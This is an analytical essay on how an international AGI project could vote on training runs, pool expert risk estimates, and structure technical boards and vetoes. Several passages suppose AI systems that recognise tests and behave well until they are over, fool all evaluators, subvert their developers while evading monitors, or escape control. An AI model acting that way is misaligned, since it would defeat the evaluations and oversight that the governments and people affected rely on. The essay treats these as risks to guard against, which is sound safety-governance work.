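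In the extreme case, all nine governments rely on one report from the developer, which is right 70% of the time. They all vote the same way, so the project approves 30% of unsafe systems under any voting rule from simple majority to unanimity. Nine yes votes then multiply the odds that the system is safe by 7/3, the same as one vote, whereas nine independent votes of the same accuracy would multiply them by 2,050.

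A milder version of this could easily arise among the nine founders in Forethought's proposal, because five of them already share intelligence. Suppose those five rely on one assessment, the other four each make their own, and every assessment is right 70% of the time. With one vote each, the five form a majority, so under a simple majority rule the project would approve an unsafe system whenever their shared assessment is wrong. That would happen 30% of the time, compared with 9.9% if all nine judged independently. Under unanimity, the project would approve about 0.24% of unsafe systems, which is still low but more than 100 times the rate for independent members.

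Adding members doesn't necessarily make a vote more accurate. Condorcet's theorem requires that members' mistakes be independent and that each member be more likely right than wrong, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between these conditions. Members may be right in most cases, but their mistakes across all those cases are correlated. Among cases with the same shared evidence, their remaining mistakes may be independent, but if that evidence is misleading, each member is more likely to be wrong than right, and adding members makes the majority even more likely to be wrong. The encyclopedia therefore rejects the idea that very large groups are infallible, though it considers it more plausible that larger groups are more reliable.

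Unlike most hazards, an advanced AI system could mislead everyone at once, because it may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. Suppose that 1% of unsafe systems do this so well that all nine members approve them, while the members judge all other systems independently, as before. Unanimity then approves about 1% of unsafe systems, some 500 times as many as in the table, but still only 4% of safe ones. A unanimous vote therefore multiplies the odds of safety by only about 4, which is weaker evidence than approval from two independent members. A vote of eight to one in favour multiplies the odds by about 380, because a system that had fooled everybody would not have received a no vote.

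A dissenting vote can, surprisingly, be reassuring, and others have noticed the same effect in courts. Marginal Revolution's *Informative jury disagreement* (2025) quotes the abstract of an article on juries that follow the herd. According to the abstract, further votes to convict add almost nothing beyond some point, while a dissent suggests that the jurors thought for themselves. *When Consensus Acquits* examines courts in which something could capture all the judges together. In such courts, the usual rule of convicting once enough judges vote to convict can fail. The paper cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, as an institution where consensus could lead to acquittal.

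An AGI project shouldn't copy that rule. If a unanimous yes stopped a training run, a member who wanted the run could vote no to prevent that. The effect also depends heavily on how often the members agree about safe systems. If each member were right about them 95% of the time, all the members would approve 63% of safe systems, and a unanimous yes would multiply the odds that a system is safe by about 63, even with the deceptive 1%.

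The more useful response is to make the evidence less uniform. Members could run different tests, using methods they had developed separately, and at least one team could look for signs that the system behaves differently when it knows someone is watching. This costs more than a single joint evaluation, and some teams would be less skilled than the best one. But if the nine governments relied on only three reports, with three governments using each, they would have only three independent judgements, and raising the quota would not increase that number.

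### Approving against one's own evidence

Members may also vote against their own findings, even if they all want the same outcome. Most of the research on this concerns juries. Convicting a defendant corresponds to proceeding with a system, because the voting rule makes both difficult. Convicting an innocent defendant is then like approving an unsafe system, and acquitting a guilty one is like rejecting a safe system.

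*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows why rational jurors might not vote according to their own impression of the evidence, even though they are supposed to. A vote matters only when it changes the result, and under a unanimity rule that happens only if everyone else has voted to convict.

Suppose one of the nine governments has an unfavourable finding. Its vote will change the result only if the other eight approve. If they all vote according to their evidence, the other eight must then have favourable findings, and eight favourable findings against one multiply the odds of safety by about 377. Unless *C* is larger than that, the government should conclude that its own finding is probably mistaken and vote yes.

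But the other eight can reason the same way, so their yes votes no longer show that they had favourable findings. Feddersen and Pesendorfer look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a pattern of voting in which no member could do better by changing only its own behaviour. In this equilibrium, members with favourable findings always vote yes, and those with unfavourable findings sometimes do.

In their model, with the nine governments as members and *C* equal to 1, members with unfavourable findings vote to approve 77% of the time. Unanimity is then both less cautious than a simple majority and worse at approving safe systems. It approves 20% of unsafe systems and stops 48% of safe ones, while a simple majority makes each mistake 9.9% of the time.

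The result is less alarming if members fear a catastrophe more. With *C* at 10, they approve against their evidence 35% of the time, and unanimity approves 0.4% of unsafe systems. That is about 200 times as many as with honest votes, but fewer than the 2.5% under a quota of six. But adding members doesn't lower the 0.4% rate. Feddersen and Pesendorfer find that under unanimity, a larger jury may even be more likely to convict an innocent defendant, whereas under any fixed proportion short of unanimity, large juries very rarely make mistakes.

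If *C* is above 377, a member with an unfavourable finding has no reason to vote yes. The quota formula also starts to give unanimity at this value, so members who would choose unanimity for their own protection can expect each other to vote honestly. The problem arises when someone imposes a stricter quota than the members want, for example to protect people outside the project. Members would then be more willing to vote yes, which would undo part of the protection.

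Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested the theory in the laboratory in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). They put participants in groups of three or six and gave each one private information about which of two states was true. They varied whether the equivalent of a conviction needed a majority or unanimity, and whether the group could deliberate first. Under unanimity, a large fraction of participants voted to convict even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But groups that needed unanimity made fewer wrongful convictions than groups that needed a majority, contrary to Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction.

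The researchers could explain both findings, at least for groups that didn't deliberate, with a model in which people sometimes make mistakes but make serious ones less often. Under unanimity, a single mistaken vote to acquit prevents a conviction. If each of nine members voted no by accident 5% of the time, a system that would otherwise have had all nine votes would be rejected 37% of the time. Unanimity may therefore be safer in practice than it would be among perfectly calculating voters, partly because people make errors. Small laboratory groups are poor evidence about governments, which have staff to work out a strategy and far more at stake, but the experiment does count against assuming that strategic voting makes unanimity useless.

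### Talking before the vote

Real jurors talk to each other, and they don't automatically acquit when they disagree. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds each of these features to the model. It finds that with either one, honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then minimises mistakes better than any other rule.

His result on disagreement doesn't transfer easily to an AGI project. *Nonunanimous Acquittals* (Povilonis, 2026) reports that 49 American states require unanimity in serious criminal cases both to convict and to acquit, and a jury that can't agree produces a mistrial. A juror's vote therefore also matters when everyone else wants to acquit, because voting to convict against one's own evidence would then turn a correct acquittal into a mistrial. This discourages strategic voting. In the earlier examples, a single no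 vote stops the run, which is like a jury that acquits unless it unanimously votes to convict. A project could copy the American arrangement by requiring nine votes to approve a run, nine to reject it for good, and more tests after any other result. But abandoning a dangerous system would then be as hard as approving one, and cautious members might reasonably refuse those terms.

Communication is the more promising part of Coughlan's reply. Suppose the nine governments reveal their findings before they vote, and *C* is 10. If at least six findings are favourable, everybody can see that the evidence justifies proceeding, so all nine vote yes; otherwise, all nine vote no. Unanimity and a simple majority would then both produce the same decisions as a quota of six.

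This makes better use of the evidence, but it makes unanimity much less cautious than it appears. The project would approve 2.5% of unsafe systems instead of the 0.002% in the table, because members with unfavourable findings would let the others persuade them. Those members would be right to do so from their own point of view, but outsiders who had counted on nine separate vetoes would have less protection than they expected.

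Honest discussion also depends on the members tolerating the same level of risk. A government that wants to stop the run at almost any level of risk has a reason to withhold a favourable finding. Even a government without that motive may have learned of a danger from a secret source and be able to tell its partners only that it is worried. *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen, 2002) quotes Feddersen as saying that unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought". A project would therefore do better to require members to submit their findings before the vote than to rely on the voting rule to encourage disclosure.

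### When any member can proceed alone

If any of the nine governments could train the system by itself, the quota would in effect be one. In the example, at least one of the nine would misjudge an unsafe system as safe 96% of the time, and all nine would face the danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*.

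In one model, several actors consider an initiative whose true value nobody knows. Each estimates the value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Suppose the initiative is harmful, with a true value one standard deviation of the error below zero. One actor alone would wrongly proceed about 16% of the time, but with four actors, the chance that at least one proceeds is about half. The actors are not selfish and their estimates are not biased. The group acts too often because the most optimistic estimate determines whether anyone proceeds, and that estimate tends to be further above the truth when there are more actors.

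Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse the obverse of Condorcet's theorem, because adding people to a group makes the majority's judgment more reliable but the most optimistic member's judgment less reliable. The curse also differs from Weitzman's free-driver problem, in which countries want different amounts of geoengineering. Under the curse, all the actors want the same thing, but one of them misjudges the risk. Agreeing on a shared risk tolerance would therefore solve the free-driver problem but not the curse.

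One remedy is for each actor to be more cautious than its own estimate suggests. In a version of the model where initiatives are as likely to be good as bad, each of two actors should proceed only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four actors, the threshold rises to 1. Each actor must know roughly how many others could act and trust them to be equally restrained. Bostrom and colleagues find that a majority vote does nearly as well as knowing the true value in their example with five actors, and it requires less reasoning from each actor. This is a reason to have a joint project, provided that its members actually give up separate training runs.

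The same mathematics applies when any one actor can block an initiative. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. In the example with nine governments, at least one would veto 96% of safe systems, just as at least one would proceed with 96% of unsafe ones. Although these probabilities are equal, the expected loss from letting anyone proceed alone is *C* times that from letting anyone veto, so a project that fears a catastrophe should be much more willing to accept unilateral vetoes than unilateral training runs.

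Bostrom and colleagues have doubts about applying their principle too widely, because much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who defied their contemporaries. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, bases its objection mainly on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting excessive deference to authority.

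That history gives little support to training a dangerous system alone. Societies survived the mavericks who turned out to be wrong, but may not survive a mistake with such a system. Competition also pushes today's developers to move faster, so they have no general reluctance to act that the unilateralist's curse could usefully offset. The argument is much stronger for disclosure. An official who reveals a test result that a government has hidden from its partners also acts alone, but gives the other members better evidence for their votes.

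Even a majority vote can go wrong if it excludes sceptics. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some actors may lack the means to undertake an initiative only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea. A vote among those who can proceed leaves these actors out. The founders of an AGI project would be countries that wanted AGI enough to pay for it, so they might underestimate the danger on average, and they would be prone to the same mistake at the same time. Raising the share of votes needed to proceed would do little to correct this, but giving votes to a few governments that had declined to invest might do more.

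## Technical boards that estimate the risk or hold a veto

A yes-or-no vote on a training run shows how many governments favour it, but not how dangerous each thinks it is. A technical board could study the evidence in more detail and give a numerical estimate of the risk. How much that estimate matters, and whose risk tolerance the project applies, depend on the board's powers.

### Whose tolerance applies

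If the board only advises, the governments' own tolerances still apply. If the nine governments with invented tolerances from 10% down to 0.01% all accept the board's estimate, the effective threshold under a simple majority is 1%, the same as without a board. They could also ignore the estimate. Most current designs and practices give experts this limited role. In CFG's blueprint, expert boards offer guidance, but the member countries keep ultimate control. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership approves or rejects them. OpenAI wants a similar limit on the US government's evaluators. Under its proposed federal framework, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, their role would be to recommend mitigations, "not to approve or block deployments".

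If a run needs the board's approval as well as the members' votes, the stricter of the board's and the members' risk tolerances applies. Suppose a majority of members would accept a risk of up to 1%. A board that accepts up to 0.3% lowers the project's threshold to 0.3%, while a board that accepts up to 3% leaves it at 1%. As long as everyone uses the same risk estimate, requiring the board's approval can't lead the project to accept more risk.

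A board that decides alone applies its own risk tolerance, unless the members have limited the risk it may accept. If they choose that limit by the same voting quota they would have used to approve the run, the highest risk the project accepts stays the same, because each government will support any limit up to its own tolerance. Delegation then replaces the governments' risk estimates with the board's but keeps the governments' tolerances, which is its main attraction. But the right limit falls when safety research speeds up, so the members would have to revise it regularly.

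Member states would also have to state the risk tolerance as a number. A safety case doesn't supply one. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that the risk is not unacceptable, and experts can't work out from test results how much risk is acceptable. If a treaty simply told the board to approve safe systems, the board would be choosing the risk tolerance, perhaps without any government having intended that.

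### The evidence a board would have in 2026

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety cases for training give a fair idea of what a board would read. They cover how the developer trains a model to behave, contains it and monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* includes among the details that developers should track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, with thresholds that block further progress, and should store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the safety case would also include dissents and "pre-mortems", in which people assume that a run has gone wrong and ask why.

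A board with this file would know much more than governments usually do. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not be enough for a deployment decision. thezvi calls them a good list to aim for but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

Turning such a file into a probability is difficult even when the argument is clear. Apollo Research's assessment of OpenAI, which thezvi describes, examines four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that hard testing does not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. In an invented example, a board sees a 5% chance that a system is inclined to subvert its developers and a 10% chance that monitors would miss this. Multiplying the two gives a risk of 0.5%.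 But a subversive system that has passed all the earlier tests is probably good at hiding. If monitors would miss such a system 60% of the time, the risk is 3%. A real board would face the same problem and might not be able to tell from the file alone which calculation was right.

A more basic problem with capability tests is that the best systems are outgrowing them. METR rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already reached that level. A board could tell that a newer system was above 16 hours but not how far above, so it might mistake a large jump in capability for a small one.

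OpenAI has since proposed a measure that could partly replace such tests. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company wants developers to show adequate safeguards before they build more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern their ability to reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggests comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity can still distinguish between two models that both solve every task in a benchmark. However, it does not measure danger, so a board would still have to judge how much monitoring each level requires.

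System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, typically rate catastrophic risks in words such as "low" instead of probabilities. One expert might take "low" to mean 1% and another 0.01%, so both would agree with the card even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when somebody has to choose, and doing nothing is one of the options, there is no alternative to imprecise and contested probabilities drawn from experts' judgement. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on. The argument applies to a board that refuses to give numbers because they would be guesses. It seems right to me only if the board also publishes how much the experts disagree, because a single figure can hide most of the disagreement.

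### Combining the experts' estimates

Suppose five experts estimate the risk of a run at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The board could take the average or the median. It could also convert each probability into odds, multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root, which gives their geometric mean. The table shows the results for these invented estimates, and how each would change if one expert gave a more extreme figure.

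| Method | Pooled estimate | If the highest estimate were 50% | If the lowest were one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.2% | 11.2% | 5.2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.66% | 0.87% | 0.07% |

With a limit of 2%, the board would refuse the run if it used the average and approve it if it used the median or the geometric mean. The average gives a lot of influence to an expert whose risk estimate is very high, and the geometric mean to one whose estimate is very low. An expert who wanted a particular result could exploit either method by exaggerating. Exaggeration has less effect on the median, but the median doesn't reflect how high the highest estimates are.

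Experts may disagree because they hold different theories of how AI systems fail. If each theory is equally likely to be right, the overall risk is the average of their estimates. One expert in five who puts the risk at 20% then adds four percentage points to the average, even if the other four see no danger. That is appropriate because there is a one-in-five chance that this expert is right. The geometric mean handles new evidence more consistently. If a test halves every expert's odds of catastrophe, it halves the pooled odds too, whether the board combines the estimates before or after the test. The average comes out at 2.7% or 2.8%, depending on the order. That inconsistency seems minor compared with the benefit of keeping a serious warning in the total, so I would use the average for catastrophic risks.

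None of these methods is right when the experts have seen different evidence. Suppose two experts both start at 10%, and each runs a separate test that lowers their estimate to 4.5%. Any average of their estimates is 4.5%, which would be correct if both had read the same test result. But if the tests are independent, the two results together lower the risk to about 2%. A board should therefore have its experts share their evidence before they give their final estimates. It should also choose its method before it sees those estimates, because someone who has already seen them could choose the method that gives the decision they want.

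### Agreement for opposite reasons

Pooling risk estimates can lead a government to refuse a training run that every government had approved using its own estimate. Suppose government A estimates the risk at 0.1% and tolerates 0.5%, while B estimates it at 5% and tolerates 10%. Both approve the run. If the board averages their estimates, it reports 2.55%. B still approves, but A would refuse if it accepted the new figure. If the board instead takes the geometric mean of the odds, the pooled estimate is 0.72%, which is still above A's limit.

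Philippe Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity* in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016). A and B disagree about both the facts and how much risk is worth taking, but the two disagreements happen to cancel out. Mongin argues that this kind of agreement is a much weaker reason for a decision than agreement among people who see the situation in the same way.

The problem also affects methods other than averaging. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) consider a group that derives its probabilities only from its members' probabilities and its values only from their values, then chooses the option with the highest expected value. They prove that if the group must also respect every unanimous preference and accept any probability on which all its members agree, its probabilities must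 be those of one member. A project that estimates risk separately from setting its risk tolerance, and doesn't let one government or expert dictate the estimate, must therefore sometimes reject a step that every member wanted.

I think it should usually accept that. If the true risk is close to 5%, A has approved a run about ten times as dangerous as it was willing to accept, so it hasn't meaningfully consented to the risk. But the pooled figure isn't always better than A's. If A has found a mistake in B's evidence, averaging puts the mistake back in. The governments should see each other's estimates and reasons and revise their own before voting. A government whose yes vote still depends on an estimate far below the board's should have to explain why.

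### Judging dangers one at a time

A board can also contradict itself by dividing its work. Suppose three members judge separately whether the risks of misuse and of losing control are acceptable, and each approves the system only if both are.

| Member | Is the misuse risk acceptable? | Is the loss-of-control risk acceptable? | Approve the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
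| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board judges each danger acceptable by two votes to one, yet a majority rejects the system, so the board's judgements are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that the problem doesn't depend on majority voting. No procedure that treats all members alike and all questions alike gives consistent results for every possible combination of consistent judgements.

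The board therefore has to decide whether to vote on each danger or on the system as a whole. Suppose each member judges each danger independently and is right 70% of the time. If only one of the two dangers is unacceptable, the board would wrongly approve the system about 17% of the time when it votes on each danger and 11% of the time when it votes on the whole system. But it would approve 61% of safe systems when it votes on each danger and only 49% when it votes on the whole system. Voting on the whole system is more cautious, and it lets members object to a danger that nobody put on the list. thezvi has a related worry about how OpenAI's guidelines list what a safety case should cover.

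A board can avoid the dilemma by having its members estimate probabilities and averaging them. Suppose the first member puts misuse and loss of control at 0.2% each, the second puts misuse at 0.2% and loss of control at 2%, and the third puts misuse at 2% and loss of control at 0.2%. The median for each danger is 0.2%, so adding the medians gives a total risk of 0.4% (ignoring the tiny chance that both happen). But the members' own totals are 0.4%, 2.2% and 2.2%, with a median of 2.2%. With a limit of 1%, a board that uses medians would approve the system if it took the median for each danger first, and reject it if it added up each member's estimates first. The average total is 1.6% either way, so a board that uses averages can divide the work between specialists and still get a consistent answer. It would need one limit for the total risk, because two dangers that are each just below a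 1% limit add up to nearly 2%.

### The safety review of the Large Hadron Collider

Scientists had to advise governments on whether a joint project, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN near Geneva, could destroy the Earth. Critics feared that collisions in the particle accelerator might create microscopic black holes that would swallow the planet, or *strangelets*, lumps of hypothetical matter that could convert ordinary matter into more strangelets.

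In 2003, a panel of independent experts found no danger from the LHC. In 2007, as the LHC neared completion, CERN's management set up a group of five physicists to update that work. They reported in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008). Four gave CERN's Theory Division as their address, and the fifth, Igor Tkachev, gave an institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) counts all five as members of the Theory Division, and says that a later version of the review removed a reference to Tkachev's CERN affiliation. It also points out that CERN had presented the 2003 panel as independent but never described this group that way.

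Their main argument was that cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy have hit the Earth often enough to amount to about 100,000 complete LHC research programmes, and the Earth still exists. The comparison is imperfect, because cosmic rays tend to produce fast particles that could fly straight through the planet, whereas the LHC could produce slow ones that stay behind. Physicists expected any black holes to decay immediately by giving off Hawking radiation, but no experiment had directly observed that radiation. Ellis and colleagues therefore added an argument that didn't rely on it. If the LHC could make such black holes, cosmic rays would also have created them in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop them, and those stars have survived. They concluded, as the 2003 panel had, that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat".

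The president of the CERN Council asked for a second opinion on the review, according to the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*. The committee set up a panel of five physicists, including Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft. The panel endorsed the review, and CERN reported that all 20 members of the committee then approved its conclusion. CERN Courier noted that this approval came before the Council met. The Council, made up of representatives of the 20 member governments, received the review at its June 2008 meeting, CERN said. There seems to be no record of the Council voting separately on whether the risk was acceptable.

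Formally, the physicists only advised. But they reported no risk at all, which left the governments nothing to decide, because any government would accept zero risk, whatever its tolerance. An AGI board probably could not report zero risk, because what it would be assessing has not already happened in nature.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, object that a safety report gives the probability of catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. The probability that matters is

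P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that its argument is flawed, and one chance in 1,000 of a catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure. This assumed rate of flaws is not especially pessimistic, since Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

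Physicists had already made such a mistake. For five years, the safety case for an American accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, relied on the Earth's survival as evidence that collisions are harmless. In 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that any living observer would find their planet intact, even if such disasters were common. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny.

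For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of destroying the Earth must then be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they see no basis for such confidence. A defender of the LHC could answer that 0.15% is still far too high for an event that no well-supported theory predicts. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody really knows what figure to use, and they commend the newer work on black holes for giving several arguments, each of which would hold even if the previous one failed. They object to treating the report as final.

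Their objection matters most when the risk estimated in a safety case is very low. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety case for an AI system has a 5% chance of being seriously flawed, and that a catastrophe would be 10% likely if it were. If the estimate is 0.01%, the real risk is about 0.5%, some 50 times higher. If the estimate is 2%, the real risk is about 2.4%. A government that tolerates only 0.1% therefore could not rely on a single safety case of this quality, however low the estimate. Several independent arguments would help, and so would Ord and colleagues' suggestion that a "red" team try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue" team makes an objective assessment, with each then criticising the other.

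### A double lock

A project can also require two assessments in case one is flawed. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares hierarchies, organisations in which a proposal needs approval at two levels, with polyarchies, in which approval from either of two units is enough. Hierarchies accept fewer bad proposals but also reject more good ones.

Suppose the technical board is right 90% of the time and each of nine governments is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. A *double lock* requires approval by both the board and a simple majority of the governments.

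| Approval needed | Safe systems approved | Unsafe systems approved |
|---|---|---|
| Board alone | 90% | 10% |
| Five of nine governments | 90% | 9.9% |
| Six of nine governments | 73% | 2.5% |
| Board or five of nine governments | 99% | 19% |
| Board and five of nine governments | 81% | 1.0% |

The double lock approves fewer unsafe systems and more safe ones than a two-thirds quota does, so the project would gain more from adding the board than from raising the quota by one vote. A more accurate board would improve both rates. If the board were right 95% of the time, the double lock would approve 86% of safe systems and about 0.5% of unsafe ones.

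The gain disappears if the board and the governments make the same mistakes. When a majority wrongly approves an unsafe system, an independent board also approves it 10% of the time. If shared evidence and assumptions raise this to 25%, the double lock approves about 2.5% of unsafe systems, no better than the two-thirds quota. At 50% it approves about 5%, and if the board always repeats the governments' mistakes it approves 9.9%, the same as a majority vote with no board. A system that deceives its testers would cause this kind of shared mistake. If 1% of unsafe systems could fool everyone and the other 99% were judged independently, the double lock would approve about 2% of unsafe systems, twice as many as in the table.

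A veto can also override strong evidence that a system is safe. If all nine governments independently find a system safe and the board disagrees, the combined evidence still multiplies the odds of safety by about 230. With an initial 10% chance that the system was unsafe, the remaining risk is about 0.05%. A project with a 1% tolerance should accept that risk, but the veto would still block the system. This is a real drawback, but nine governments would seldom have nine independent sources of evidence, and the board could reconsider once it had seen their reasons.

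OpenAI recommends that several senior managers at a company review the safety case for a training run and that each be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report from a Chinese technology site. The reviewers include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Four independent reviewers who were each right 90% of the time would approve only one unsafe system in 10,000, but they would also reject about a third of safe ones. Managers who read the same file and work for the same company are far from independent. thezvi would add the company's board and members of its technical staff, to avoid concentrating the vetoes at one level of management. An international project could also draw some of its reviewers from outside the organisation that trains the system.

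### What happened before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he writes that people at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle at anywhere from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the high figures and management gave the very low ones. He notes that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

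People disagreed in the same way about the main engines. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000.

NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, or about one flight in 68. The average of the two extreme estimates for the whole shuttle is about 1 in 200, while the geometric mean of the odds is about 1 in 3,100. In this case, simple averaging preserved much more of the engineers' warning. The engineers' own estimate was closer to the actual loss rate than either pooled figure, but pooling provides no way to know in advance whose estimate is right. The managers depended on keeping to a launch schedule, which is a good reason to give their optimism less weight.

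The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that the rubber seals might fail in the cold. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that the launch would not have happened if the engineers had held a veto instead of only advising. It proposes requiring four groups to sign off on a risky deployment and letting any of them stop work immediately in an emergency.

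According to the commission's account of that night, Thiokol at first recommended against launching. A NASA official objected strongly but said he would not launch against the company's recommendation, so Thiokol had something close to a veto. Its managers then overruled their own engineers and recommended the launch. A veto protects a project only if the people who understand the danger can use it and nobody with a schedule to keep can overrule them. The experts on an AGI project's board should therefore vote on its verdict themselves, and neither the project's director nor the governments that appointed the experts should be able to change it.

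### Who chooses the experts

Governments could still influence the board's verdict through appointments. If each of the nine governments picks one expert who shares its outlook, the board will tend to split as the governments do and repeat their mistakes. If a majority of governments picks the whole board, its veto hardly protects the minority. The project could instead require a supermajority to appoint each expert, for a single long term, so that no expert needs to please a government to be reappointed. But a minority of governments could then leave seats empty. The treaty would need a rule that a board without enough experts cannot approve anything, or governments in a hurry could escape the veto by blocking appointments.

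The developer also has influence because it controls most of the evidence. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, for example, lets Apollo publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something. An assessor that can only publish has to accept such limits or leave. A board with a veto can refuse to approve a run until it gets the evidence, which is a strong reason to give it more than an advisory role. But a veto also makes capturing the board more worthwhile, especially if its experts expect to work for the developer afterwards.

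A more principled objection to giving experts the final decision is that knowing how a system might fail doesn't entitle anyone to decide how much risk other people should run. Governments are likely to insist on this. Many EU governments have voted against genetically modified crops that the EU's own food safety experts considered safe. In the debate over OpenAI's proposed federal framework, the commentator Dean W. Ball, quoted by thezvi, worried that government testing could become a de facto licensing system. That worry has less force inside an international project, because the governments would own the system and somebody would have to approve each run anyway.

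The strongest argument for involving experts is that they improve the risk estimate, and a board can have power over the estimate without choosing how much risk to tolerate. The member states could set a limit on the total risk in advance, review it every few months, and let the board veto any step it judged to be above the limit. They would still vote on steps below the limit, so they could be more cautious than the board but could not overrule it by claiming that a dangerous run was safe.

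Countries outside the project could nominate some of the experts. These nominees would gain little from the project's success, so they would have less reason to overlook bad news, and they would probably ask different questions from the founders' own scientists. But the countries that chose them might tolerate no risk at all, and the nominees could then veto every proposal to train or deploy a system. Publishing each expert's estimate and reasoning would make such use of the veto easier to detect.

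## Many scaling decisions in sequence

A project that builds AGI in stages will vote many times, so a risk that looks small at each vote can become large overall. Suppose the members approve twenty steps, each with an independent 1% chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all of them is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, which leaves an 18% chance of catastrophe. To keep the total to 1%, the members could accept only about 0.05% a step. (These risks, and those in the examples that follow, are invented.)

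### How the total depends on the link between steps

The total risk can be much lower if every step depends on the same assumption. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the project's training method has a flaw that makes any step catastrophic, and that all twenty steps are safe without it. The total risk is then 1% however many steps there are, because the flaw would cause a catastrophe at the first step.

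The total risk can also be slightly higher than 18%. Suppose at most one of the twenty steps is dangerous, perhaps the one that first produces a system able to escape its developers, and each has a 1% chance of being that step. The total risk is then 20%. Each safe step slightly raises the risk of the remaining ones, so after nineteen safe steps the risk of the last is about 1.2%.

If the members can tell which step is dangerous, they should concentrate on that one. If nineteen steps each carry a 0.01% risk and one carries a 10% risk, the total risk is about 10.2%. Skipping the dangerous step would reduce the total to about 0.2%, whereas making the other nineteen safer would reduce it by less than 0.2 percentage points.

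Survival can also be evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the method is flawed, and that a flawed method gives each step a 10% chance of catastrophe. The first step carries a 1% risk, as before, but each safe step makes it less likely that the method is flawed. The total risk over twenty steps is 8.8% instead of 18%, and a project that survived all twenty would face a 0.13% risk at the next.

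An AGI project should not rely much on a safe record, because each scaling decision produces a more capable system. We can learn little about a system strong enough to escape from one that is too weak to, and a deceptive system might behave well until it could succeed. A safe record is more reassuring when the project keeps using the same system in the same way. Near misses are often more informative than survival. After an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, a project should raise its risk estimates for later steps even though no catastrophe followed.

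### A limit per step or a total budget

The simplest rule limits the risk of each step, but a project can get around it by dividing the work. A training run with a 3% risk would break a 1% limit. If the project split the run into four stages with a risk of about 0.76% each, every stage would pass its vote, but the total risk would still be 3%. This can happen unintentionally, since engineers have good reasons to train in stages.

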